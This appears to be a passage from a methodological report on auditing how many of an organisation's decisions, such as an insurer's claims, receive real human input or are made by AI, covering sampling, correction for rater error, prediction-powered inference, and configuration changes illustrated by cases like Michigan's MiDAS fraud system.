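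Employees often conceal their use of AI. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. KPMG reported that 57% of employees hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. The survey covers all kinds of tasks, most of which aren't binding decisions, so it doesn't show how many decisions are affected. In their software projects, Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in 17% of changes by June 2026. They call this a minimum, because a programmer can use AI on their own computer without leaving a trace in the project's records.

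The insurer could check its network records for visits to chatbot sites, or survey staff anonymously about their chatbot use. Neither method shows whether the chatbot chose the outcome or only improved the wording, so someone would also have to interview examiners about particular claims.

The opposite error occurs when people settle a case by phone or in a meeting. Suppose a hospital calls an insurer's supervisor about 300 disputed claims, and they agree that the insurer will pay. The supervisor marks the claims as eligible, and a fixed rule pays them overnight. If the extract leaves out the status change, the log shows 300 payments without human input. If this happened to 10,000 of the claims in Group A over a year, the true share without human input would be 84%, not 85%. An analyst could search the notes attached to each claim, compare payment dates with calendars and call records, and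 ask staff about a sample of claims that appear automated. The two errors don't cancel out because they affect different figures. Hidden chatbot use makes the AI share too low, and hidden conversations make the share without human input too high.

### Is it enough to be able to intervene?

Even with perfect records, people would disagree about which approvals count. Anthropic advises against requiring approval of every action, on the view that people can oversee an agent by monitoring it and stepping in when needed. Someone who has to approve everything may stop reading, but can focus on what matters if they watch for trouble instead. Bodkin and colleagues take the opposite view, at least for AI research, calling approval without comprehension "meaningless". The Arizona law also requires an individual judgement on each refusal.

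The two views classify Group B differently. The middle row uses the estimate from the planted errors:

| What counts as human input | Group B approvals that count | No human input | AI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being able to monitor and intervene | 130,000 | 85% | 5% |
| A considered judgement, if 30% of approvals had one | 39,000 | 94% | 14% |
| A considered judgement, if no approval had one | None | 98% | 18% |

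The first view also affects Group A. If a supervisor watches a dashboard of automatic payments and can stop them, then people could have intervened in all 850,000 of that group's claims. The share without human input would fall to zero, although nobody had looked at any of those claims. Because a firm can bring this measure to zero by installing a dashboard, the measure can't track how much of its decision-making the firm has handed to software.

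Monitoring can still catch widespread errors. If a faulty update made the model refuse 40% of claims instead of 10%, a supervisor would probably notice within hours, perhaps sooner than examiners who each saw a few of the refusals. But a single wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal on a dashboard. Only someone who considers that claim can protect the patient, so monitoring alone shouldn't count as human input on it.

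Requiring a considered judgement can also be too strict. An examiner needs only a glance to refuse a bill for trimming 13 toenails, so her quick approval of a bill is real if she saw the number and could have refused to sign. The insurer could report how many claims had a real approval of this kind and, in a separate column, how many others someone was monitoring. To test the monitoring, the insurer could plant errors and count how many the supervisor stops before payment.

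## How should decisions be sampled, and errors corrected?

If it takes half an hour to check whether an approval was real, checking all of the insurer's million claims would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 280 people. In practice the insurer has to check a sample and use it to estimate the rest. A sample of 600 claims would take 300 hours.

The audit still needs the full log as its *frame*, the list from which the auditor draws the sample. The log records the number of claims, the value of each and whose account closed it. The auditor then determines, for the sampled claims only, whether anything a person did could really have changed the outcome.

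### How many decisions to check

The simplest design is a *simple random sample*, in which every claim has the same chance of selection. The number of claims it needs is

**n = z²p(1 − p) ÷ e²**

Here *p* is the share the auditor expects to find, *e* is the margin of error they will accept, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. At that level, about 95 of every 100 such samples would give a range that contains the true share. Auditors who don't know what share to expect use *p* = 0.5, because it requires the largest sample. For a margin of ±5 percentage points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2, so they need 385 claims. If they can safely expect a share near 90%, they need only 139. For a margin of ±1 point at *p* = 0.5, they need 9,604 claims, because cutting the margin to a fifth multiplies the sample by 25.

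The formula doesn't include the total number of claims. A sample of 385 works as well for a hundred million claims as for one million, and a total of 1,000 claims still requires a sample of 278. *ISA (Ireland) 530 (Updated October 2022)* (2022), the Irish audit regulator IAASA's edition of the international standard on sampling, similarly describes the effect of population size as negligible for large populations. A small insurer therefore can't reduce its sample much just because it handles fewer claims.

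The same arithmetic works for sampling moments in time. In the 1930s L. H. C. Tippett, a statistician at a cotton-research institute in Manchester, described a method of "snap readings", in which an observer toured a mill and noted whether each machine was running or stopped. The share of readings in which a machine was stopped estimated the share of time it was idle, so nobody had to time it continuously. Industrial engineers developed this into *work sampling*, which uses random moments so that workers can't prepare for the observer and regular breaks don't distort the result.

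If its log lacks opening times, the insurer could use work sampling to estimate how long its examiners spend on approvals. Suppose ten examiners work 1,800 hours a year each, and a program records what is on an examiner's screen at 385 random moments. If 20% of the records show a Group B claim, where examiners approve a model's recommendation, the examiners spend about 3,600 hours a year on that group, or about 100 seconds on each of its 130,000 claims. The margin on the 20% is ±4 points, so the average is probably between 80 and 120 seconds. Work sampling measures time, not decisions, and the insurer can't use it on last year's work.

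### What financial auditors do

Financial auditors already test human approvals by sampling. In *attribute sampling*, they check each selected transaction for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a manager authorised the payment, and count the failures, called deviations. Under the British edition of the international standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the deviation rate in the sample is also the projected rate for the whole population.

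The US standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, gives the example of an auditor who is willing to tolerate deviations in 5% of transactions and checks 60. If the auditor finds no deviations, they may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. A true rate of exactly 5% would produce no deviations in a sample of 60 only 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% of the time. If the auditor finds two or more deviations, they may conclude that the risk is too high, since a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer about 42% of the time.

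If none of *n* cases has some property, a related shortcut puts the upper 95% limit on its true rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, where p is the rate. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, though according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, its origin is unknown and the medical literature discussed it as early as 1975. Drug companies use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials.

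If the insurer audited 300 Group A claims, which have no human event in the log, and found no human input in any of them, the upper limit on the share of Group A claims with human input would be about 1%. That could still be about 8,500 claims in a group of 850,000. If the insurer audited only 30 claims and again found no human input, the limit would be about 10%. The higher limit would result from the smaller sample and wouldn't be evidence that people were involved more often.

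An audit of accounts tests whether a rate is low enough to tolerate, while the insurer wants an estimate of the rate itself, with a margin of error on both sides. An audit of accounts also relies on documents, and the PCAOB notes that sampling generally doesn't suit controls that leave no documentary evidence of having been performed. An examiner's careful reading of a file may leave none, so the insurer's auditors would have to rely on records of opened files, questions to examiners and the other tests already described.

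The auditors won't find enough evidence to decide on some claims. Financial auditors ordinarily count such items as deviations, which is a sensible precaution when testing a control but would bias the insurer's estimate in one direction. It is better to count the undecided claims both ways, as with log entries that name no user. If the auditors couldn't decide on 15 of 300 Group B claims, the result for that group would span five percentage points, but the share for all claims would span only 0.65 points, because Group B makes up 13% of them.

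Dropping the undecided claims would be riskier. Examiners who have left the company can't answer questions, and they may have been the ones who signed fastest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), a guide to combining human and machine labels, shows that when the chance of a missing answer depends on the answer itself, all the methods it compares give biased estimates, including the ordinary one that uses only human labels.

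### Strata, dollars and clusters

A simple random sample of 600 claims would contain about 510 from Group A, 78 from Group B and 12 from Group C, where examiners work the claims themselves. Twelve is too few, because Group C accounts for 45% of the money. In a *stratified* sample, the auditor divides the frame into groups and draws a separate random sample from each, and so can check more of the claims that matter most or vary most. Each group's results apply only to that group, so the auditor has to weight them by the group's true size before combining them with the others.

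*Monetary-unit sampling* selects dollars instead of claims. The auditor picks 600 of the insurer's 665 million dollars at random and audits the claims they belong to, so a $15,000 claim is 75 times as likely to be chosen as a $200 one. The sample would contain about 153 selections from Group A, 176 from Group B and 271 from Group C. The proportion of selected dollars that belong to claims without human input directly estimates the share by value. To estimate the share by count, the auditor has to weight each selection by one divided by the claim's value. A few very small claims can then dominate the result, so this design is a poor choice for an insurer that mainly wants the share by count.

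The auditor could save time by drawing *clusters*, such as all the claims that one examiner approved on one day, because a single interview could then cover 30 of them. But an examiner who skims one file in the morning will probably skim the next, so 30 claims from one day provide less information than 30 from all over the year. Statisticians multiply the variance of the estimate by

**1 + (m − 1)ρ**

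where *m* is the number of claims in each cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than any other claims to 1 for identical. Suppose the auditor checks 300 Group B claims as ten days of 30 each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The factor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 300 claims are worth only about 77 independent ones, and the margin for the group rises from about ±5.5 points to ±11. Many small clusters are therefore better than a few large ones. IAASA warns against the extreme version, which auditors call block selection, because a single run of neighbouring items usually differs from the rest of the population.

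*Systematic* selection, such as taking every 50th claim from a list, is convenient but can produce an unrepresentative sample if the list has a pattern that repeats at the same interval. If an examiner submits approvals in batches of 50 and reads only the first file in each, an auditor who takes every 50th approval could select only files the examiner read, or none of them.

### The insurer's audit

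The insurer chooses a stratified sample of 200 claims from Group A, 300 from Group B and 100 from Group C. It takes the most from Group B because nobody knows how many of those approvals were real. The auditors find the following:

| Group | Claims audited | No real human input | Estimated claims without it | Estimated value without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 196 (98%) | 833,000 of 850,000 | $166.6 million of $170 million |
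| B | 300 | 180 (60%) | 78,000 of 130,000 | $117 million of $195 million |
| C | 100 | 5 (5%) | 1,000 of 20,000 | $15 million of $300 million |
| Total | 600 | 381 | 912,000 of 1,000,000 | $298.6 million of $665 million |

In the four Group A claims with human input, a supervisor had settled the claim by phone before a rule paid it. In the five Group C claims without human input, the examiner had copied the model's recommendation without considering the case. The result for Group B means 40% of the approvals were real, slightly more than the 30% in the earlier example of planted errors.

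The share without human input is

**(0.85 × 0.98) + (0.13 × 0.60) + (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.912**

or 91.2%, compared with 85% in the log. The log missed 79,000 claims in Groups B and C where a person's name hid the absence of any real input, and wrongly included 17,000 in Group A. An auditor who forgot to weight the groups would divide 381 by 600 and report 63.5%, which describes the sample but not the insurer.

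To find the margin of error, the auditor squares each group's share of all claims, multiplies it by *p*(1 − *p*), and divides by the number audited:

| Group | Calculation | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85² × 0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 200 | 0.0000708 |
| B | 0.13² × 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 300 | 0.0000135 |
| C | 0.02² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 100 | 0.0000002 |
| Total | | 0.0000845 |

The square root of the total is 0.0092, and 1.96 times that is 0.018. The share is therefore 91.2% ± 1.8 points, or between 89.4% and 93.0%. A simple random sample of 600 claims would have given a margin of ±2.3 points, and matching the stratified sample's margin would have taken about 950.

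Group A is so large that it accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty, even though nearly all of its claims had the same result. The ±1.8 margin is also slightly too narrow, because the formula is less reliable with only four claims. An exact calculation puts the proportion of Group A with human input between about 0.5% and 5%, or roughly 5,000 to 43,000 claims. If the insurer cared only about the count, it would do best to audit about 380 claims from Group A, 205 from Group B and 15 from Group C, which would reduce the margin to ±1.5 points. But it could work out this split only after a first audit had shown roughly what to expect.

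By value, the share without human input is $298.6 million ÷ $665 million, or about 45%, compared with 26% in the log. This assumes that within each group, a claim's value is unrelated to whether anyone really considered it, which may be false. Suppose examiners skim the cheaper claims in Group B, so that the 78,000 nominal approvals average $1,000 and the 52,000 real ones average $2,250. The group's value without human input would then fall from $117 million to $78 million, and the insurer's share from 45% to 39%. The auditors can check for such a pattern in the 300 claims they have already judged, or avoid the assumption by sampling dollars instead of claims.

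The insurer counts a claim towards the AI share only if a learned model set the outcome. A model closed 50,000 claims in Group A, and if the audit's 98% holds equally for rules and the model, 49,000 of those had no human input. Adding 78,000 from Group B and 1,000 from Group C gives 128,000 claims, or 12.8%, compared with 5% from the log alone. By value, the AI share is $141.8 million of $665 million, or about 21%, compared with 1.5% from the log alone.

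The assumption about the model's 50,000 claims is hard to check, because a random sample of 200 from Group A would include only about 12 of them. If the model had closed all four claims that had human input, only 8 of the 12 would count as AI decisions, and the AI share would fall to 11.2%. If it had closed none of the four, the share would be 12.9%. The insurer should therefore treat claims closed by rules and claims closed by the model as separate groups in its next audit.

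### Correcting a rater who makes mistakes

These margins cover only *sampling risk*, the chance that the selected claims differ from the rest. The PCAOB distinguishes this from *nonsampling risk*, which includes an auditor's failure to recognise a problem in a document they have read. Checking more claims, or even all of them, doesn't reduce nonsampling risk.

If the auditors know how often a rater is wrong, they can correct for it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A rater's *sensitivity* is the proportion of cases with the property that they mark correctly, and *specificity* is the proportion of cases without it that they mark correctly. The rate they report is made up of correct and false positives:

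**observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)**

Solving for the true rate gives

**true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For example, 73% of AI agents' tool calls appeared to involve a person. Nearly all of the AI rater's known errors were false reports of a person, so its sensitivity is close to 1. Anthropic gave no figure for specificity. If specificity were 0.8, the true share would be (0.73 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.53 ÷ 0.8, or about 66%. Out of 1,000 calls, 662.5 would then involve a person, and the rater would mark all of these correctly. It would also wrongly mark a fifth of the other 337.5, or 67.5 calls, which gives the observed total of 730.

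Such errors distort estimates of rare properties most. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether pairs of reviewers had made similar criticisms of scientific papers, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. Where the model found about 20% of pairs similar, correcting for its errors changed the result by less than a percentage point. With the same error rates, an observed 5% would be corrected to about 2%. If the insurer used such a rater to look for human input in Group A, where the true rate is 2%, the rater would mark 4.9% of claims, most of them wrongly.

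The formula depends on good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from cases that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates. If the specificity of 0.8 came from 100 calls known to have no person involved, and sensitivity were certain, the corrected 66% would have a margin of about ±3.3 points. Sampling error from the nearly one million calls would add almost nothing to it, so labelling another 100 calls by hand would narrow the margin far more than rating another million by machine.

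The corrected estimate is much less certain when the rater is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the variance grows with 1 ÷ J², where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If J falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the variance is four times as large and the margin twice as wide. At J = 0, the rater is as likely to mark a case that lacks the property as one that has it, and the correction formula would divide by zero.

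Two recent studies of AI raters show how the correction can fail. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether AI-recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI rater flagged no defects in a batch of customer transactions where people confirmed 23. The correction can't recover anything from an observed rate of zero, so only human review could reveal those defects.

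Error rates can also differ between kinds of case, as they did between catalogues in the first of these studies. A specificity measured on the insurer's Group B, where examiners leave a brief approval, might not apply to Group C, where they write long explanations, so the insurer would need labelled claims from both. It should also hide the AI's verdict from the people labelling the claims. The form used in the catalogue study displayed the verdict, which could have biased the human labels towards it and made the AI look more accurate than it was.

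The insurer's human auditors make mistakes too, and the same formula applies. If they mistook one in ten nominal approvals in Group B for real ones and never made the opposite mistake, the true figure would be 60% ÷ 0.9, or 67%, and the share for all claims would rise to about 92%. The insurer could estimate such errors by having a second auditor examine some claims more thoroughly.

### Combining AI and human labels

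So far the AI rater and the human auditors have worked separately. The insurer could instead have an AI rate all 130,000 Group B approvals and use the 300 audited ones to correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a general method for this, which they describe in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For a share, it is

**estimate = AI's share on all cases − (AI's share on the audited cases − auditors' share on the same cases)**

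The part in brackets is the *rectifier*, which measures how far the AI's errors shift the result. Suppose the AI marks 66% of all Group B approvals as nominal, and on the 300 audited claims it compares with the auditors as follows:

| | Auditors: nominal | Auditors: real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: nominal | 171 | 24 | 195 |
| AI: real | 9 | 96 | 105 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

The AI marked 65% of these claims as nominal and the auditors 60%, so the rectifier is five points, and the estimate for the group is 66% − 5% = 61%. The margin is

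**1.96 × √(variance of the AI's errors ÷ n + variance of the AI's labels ÷ N)**

where *n* is the number of audited cases and *N* the number that only the AI rated. The AI was wrong on 33 of the 300 claims, which gives its errors a variance of 33 ÷ 300 − 0.05² = 0.1075. With *N* so large, the second term hardly matters, and the margin is ±3.7 points. The auditors' labels alone gave ±5.5 points, and they would have had to check about 670 claims to do as well as the combined method.

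How much the combined method reduces the need for human labels depends on how accurate the AI is. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on several datasets by counting how many human labels it and the ordinary method needed to reach the same conclusion. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, the combined method needed 189 labels and the ordinary method 449. In an analysis of health insurance, the combined method needed 5,569 and the ordinary method 6,653, only 16% fewer. Using the AI's labels without correction gave ranges that missed the true value in all the applications.

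With a poor AI rater, the original method can give a wider margin of error than using the auditors' labels alone. If the AI disagreed with the auditors on half of the 300 claims, equally in both directions, the variance of its errors would be 0.5 and the margin about ±8 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the AI's labels less weight when they are less accurate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs. These reduce to the ordinary formulas when the AI's labels carry no information.

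According to Song and colleagues, the audited claims must come from the same population as the rest, as in a random sample. The insurer also must not develop the AI rater on the same claims it later uses to correct the rater's errors, a mistake known as double-dipping. If staff rewrote the rater's instructions until it agreed with the auditors on those 300 claims, it would look more accurate than it is on the other 129,700, and the margin would be too narrow. If the insurer has no rater ready, it can use the variant in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023), which trains a model on some of the labelled cases and corrects it with the others, then repeats this with the cases swapped.

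If the insurer reuses this year's audit next year to save money, the older Rogan–Gladen formula has an advantage, because, as Lee and colleagues show, it still works if the true share changes but the rater's error rates don't. In the table, the AI's sensitivity to nominal approvals is 171 ÷ 180 = 0.95 and its specificity is 96 ÷ 120 = 0.8. If 90% of approvals were nominal next year, the AI would label 87.5% as nominal. Subtracting this year's five-point overestimate would give 82.5%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct share, (0.875 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 90%. But examiners who learned that the insurer checks opening times might start opening files without reading them. The AI's error rates would then change, and the insurer would need a new audit to measure them.

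### Decisions missing from the frame

A sample can't include decisions that are missing from the frame. Suppose a learned model screens bills as they arrive and rejects 50,000 a year before they get a claim number. If those rejections bind the insurer and nobody looks at them, the true share of decisions without human input is 962,000 of 1,050,000, or 91.6%, barely different from before, but the AI share rises from 12.8% to 17% (178,000 of 1,050,000). Auditing all one million logged claims would not reveal the difference, and neither formula for correcting errors would help, because both adjust only the labels of cases in the frame.

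The FRC standard requires financial auditors to obtain evidence that the population they sample from is complete. The PCAOB notes that sampling recorded items can't uncover omitted ones, so the auditor has to start from a source that includes them. For example, an auditor looking for unrecorded sales can pick shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts.

The insurer's auditors could likewise take a random sample of 300 bills from hospitals' own records and look for each one in the claims log. If all 300 were there, the rule of three would put the missing proportion at no more than about 1% of those hospitals' bills. If 15 were missing, the auditors would estimate that about 5% of the bills never reached the log and could investigate why. The check would still miss treatment that a hospital never billed because the insurer had refused to authorise it. The auditors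 would have to start from the hospitals' requests for authorisation to find those cases.

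## Which choices never appear as events?

Tracing bills back to hospitals can uncover claims that never reached the insurer's log, but not decisions that concern no particular claim. Suppose a fixed rule pays covered claims below $500, and a manager at the insurer raises that limit to $1,000. Before the change, 60,000 claims a year between those amounts went to Group B, where an examiner approved a model's recommendation. Now the rule pays them within seconds, so they move to Group A, which has no human event.

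The manager has made a *configuration decision*, a choice of rule, threshold, model or permission that settles many later cases at once. The log still has rows for each of the 60,000 claims. It has no row for the new limit, because every row belongs to a claim and the limit belongs to none of them. Yet the change alters all of the insurer's figures:

| Measure | Limit of $500 | Limit of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
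| Claims with no human event | 85% | 91% |
| The same, by value | 26% | 32% |
| AI share, if all Group B approvals are nominal | 18% | 12% |
| No human input, using the audit's results | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The second row assumes that the 60,000 claims average $750. The AI share falls because a fixed rule now settles claims that the model had in effect been settling. The last row uses the audit's finding that 60% of Group B approvals were nominal. If the same percentage applies to the claims that moved, 36,000 of them already had no human input, and the manager removed human input from only 24,000.

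Other configuration decisions leave equally little in the log:

| Change | What the claims log shows |
|---|---|
| Developers install a version of model-02 that recommends refusing more scans | The same account name, with more refusals |
| Someone adds a sentence to an agent's prompt, telling it to refuse claims without a referral letter | The same steps, with different outcomes |
| A vendor updates its coding checks overnight | Rejections of bills that rules-01 used to pay |
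| The examiners' form now opens with "refuse" already selected | More refusals, each under an examiner's name |
| An administrator lets an agent issue payments as well as propose them | No more approvals before those payments |

With the vendor's update, perhaps nobody at the insurer chose anything. The form's default is the hardest choice to notice, because it changes outcomes while a person still appears to decide every claim.

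### From officials to system designers

Street-level bureaucrats are officials, such as benefit workers and police officers, who deal with citizens directly and have real freedom in applying the rules. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, which looks at Dutch public agencies, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that in large agencies handling thousands of similar cases, this freedom passes to the people who design the software.

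Their main example is student grants. Officials once decided each grant personally. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department refused a student he had seen arriving by car. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, staff only typed the forms into the computer, which made the decision. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

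Before traffic fines changed in 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine.

Bovens and Zouridis thought the software applied the law more evenly than officials had. But someone had to turn the law into code and define its vague terms. The designers of the student-grant system, for example, had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Their misreading applied to everyone, not just to the students in one official's files.

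Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) revisited the argument in *Automated Discretion*. They think designers' freedom has grown since 2000. Computers decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. The software also chose which cases officials would see. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and proposes changes to the system. Managers have formal authority because they must approve the changes, but the developers steer much of what gets built.

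The evidence from other researchers is mixed. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that staff in such agencies still had some freedom of interpretation but that the software concealed it. Putri and Syahrina, in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, reviewed 21 case studies published between 2020 and 2025. Officials lost more freedom in job-market services, where decisions are highly standardised, and kept the most in policing, though only one of the 21 studies covered policing.

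A change at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) provides stronger evidence that settings can affect decisions people still make. ICE officers deciding whether to detain someone use a risk-assessment tool, which until 2017 could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release recommendation, although officers could still order a release. Hausman, in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the sudden change to isolate its effect and found that releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. A log of these decisions would show an officer deciding both before and after the change, so the share of decisions with a human event would stay the same even though the setting changed the outcome in roughly one case in twenty.

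Outsiders may not learn of such changes for years. The Intercept (2020), citing data that the New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained under freedom-of-information law, reported that ICE had removed the tool's bond option in 2015.

Software can also limit the reasons that officials give. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes a program that US disability examiners must use to assess claims and explain their decisions. The Social Security Administration changed the program so that examiners could no longer inadvertently base a determination on one particular rule, but it did not change the regulation. A court reviewing a case sees only the explanation that the program produced, so the judge can't tell if the program blocked a line of reasoning. Talbert doesn't estimate how many outcomes this changed, so his example is weaker evidence than Hausman's.

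### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, its developers meant it to search for discrepancies in claimants' records, determine automatically whether they had committed fraud, and collect the money by taking their tax refunds and part of their wages. Bridge Michigan (2021) reported that the system cost $52 million and was supposed to save money partly by removing human review.

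Several settings combined to produce the fraud findings. One was a rule for spreading income, which led to many false matches, according to midpage (2019), a summary of an appeal ruling in the case. For example, a woman might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight weeks. If software spreads her earnings evenly, she appears to have earned $500 in every week, including those when she claimed to be out of work.

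MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which according to midpage didn't explain what had raised the suspicion. The agency had programmed the software with *logic trees*, fixed sequences of if-then rules. Justia's summary of a later appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), explains that a claimant who didn't return the questionnaire or who chose certain answers was found to have committed fraud. The agency therefore treated silence as proof of fraud, even though the claimant might not have seen the questionnaire.

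By August 2015 the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017), a union newspaper, found no fraud in 20,965. That is 93.5%, which agrees with the 93% error rate that Associated Press (2017) reported for automated cases. But this rate doesn't apply to all of the agency's fraud findings, as two later counts show:

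| Review | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated findings, reported in December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Progress by May 2017 | Part of a group of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| Completed review, August 2017 | More than 62,000 | About 70% |

The May figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the August one from WKAR (2017), which reported about 44,000 reversals. Applying the 93% to all 62,000 cases would have predicted about 58,000 reversals. The final review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed.

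In the fully automated cases, no employee judged whether the individual claimant had committed fraud. The agency chose the rules, and FindLaw's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* shows that claimants also sued two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, which played key roles in the system. Kohl, a law professor at Wayne State University, attributes the design to the state's fear of fraud. Like Cigna's list of codes, the logic trees were fixed rules, so the AI share of the fraud findings would be zero.

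In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the court accepted that software might not have handled the five claimants' cases alone. But the agency still applied its logic trees, which required a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't reply. An employee following that rule would have left a human event in the log without being able to change the outcome.

In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17 (2016). If they did, the share of findings with a human event would have risen from close to zero to 100%, even if nobody had corrected the logic trees. The state later dropped criminal charges against 186 people and said it would refund $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty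 Automated System Finally Settled*).

### Where a record of the change survives

Configuration decisions often leave traces outside the event log, mostly in systems that IT staff use:

| Record | What it usually contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change ticket, a request to alter a system | Who asked for the change, why, and who approved it | Urgent changes that staff made without a ticket |
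| Version control, which stores every revision of a program's code | The exact edit, its author and its time | Settings that sit in a database instead of the code |
| Change documents in business databases (ERP systems) | The old value, the new value, the account and the time | The reason, and any field for which nobody switched on logging |
| Model registry, a catalogue of a firm's models | Each version and when it went into use | A vendor's model that changes while its name stays the same |

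An analyst can connect these records to the claims log by building a table of settings, with one row for each value and the dates when it applied. The row for the new payment limit would read "$1,000, from 1 July, chosen by the claims manager, ticket 88". The analyst then looks up the value in force at the time of each decision. If the change did take effect on 1 July, only about 30,000 claims would move in the first year, and the share with no human event would be 88%.

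The dates show which claims the insurer decided under the new limit, but not which ones the limit affected. The rules close 860,000 claims a year with the new, higher limit, and would have paid 800,000 of those automatically under the old one. To find the other 60,000, the analyst has to *replay* the claims, running each one through the old and new settings and keeping those whose route or outcome differs. This is easy for a payment limit. For a learned model, the insurer needs the old version and the data it would have received. An AI agent may answer differently each time, so the analyst has to run each claim several times under both the old and new prompts.

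Old systems can make a replay impossible. In the Dutch child-benefit and tax systems, Zouridis and colleagues found the rules "virtually untraceable". The systems had grown over many years, and even IT experts couldn't separate the decision rules from the rest of the software.

The time recorded for an edit can also differ from the time it takes effect. A programmer might save an edit on Monday, release it to a tenth of the servers on Thursday, and release it to the rest a week later. The insurer could avoid this problem by having the software record the version of each rule, model and prompt with every decision, as the fuller record for Claim 1002 does for model-02.

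### Inferring a change that nobody recorded

Process mining has two methods for studying change, which need different data. Christian Günther and colleagues introduced one of them, *change mining*, in 2006 for workflow systems that let staff alter a process while it is running, for example by inserting or removing a step. Change mining uses these systems' logs of each alteration to map which alterations tend to follow which. It could show that the insurer usually raises a payment limit soon after a backlog builds up, but only if someone had logged the changes.

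*Concept-drift detection* doesn't need such a log. It looks for when cases start to behave differently. *CONDA-PM* (2020), a review of these methods, finds that they all rely on an event log and detect a change through its effect on cases. Not all of them identify when the change happened. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) separates methods that detect only that a process has changed from those that also locate the change.

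A simple statistical test would be enough for the insurer's new limit. The analyst compares the share of claims with no human event in two periods:

**z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))**

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares in the two periods, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of claims, and *p* is the share for both periods together. The insurer decides about 19,200 claims a week. If the share is 85% one week and 91% the next, z is 0.06 ÷ 0.0033, or about 18. Chance alone rarely produces a value above 2. The analyst could break the claims down by amount and would see that the whole change is in claims between $500 and $1,000. Decision mining on each period separately would find the old and new limits.

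Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Suppose a new model version raises the refusal rate for one rare treatment from 10% to 20%, and the insurer receives ten such claims a week. The analyst would need about 196 claims from before the change and 196 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, the new version would have been in use for four and a half months. Monitoring 1,000 treatments at the usual 5% threshold would also produce about 50 false alarms a week, even if nothing had changed.

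Many published methods look for changes in the order of steps, which would be little help in detecting a higher payment limit. The method in *A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams* (Lu, Chen and Poon, 2021) treats each new behaviour as a possible sign of change. A higher limit changes only how many claims are paid automatically and how many are approved by examiners, and the log already contains both behaviours.

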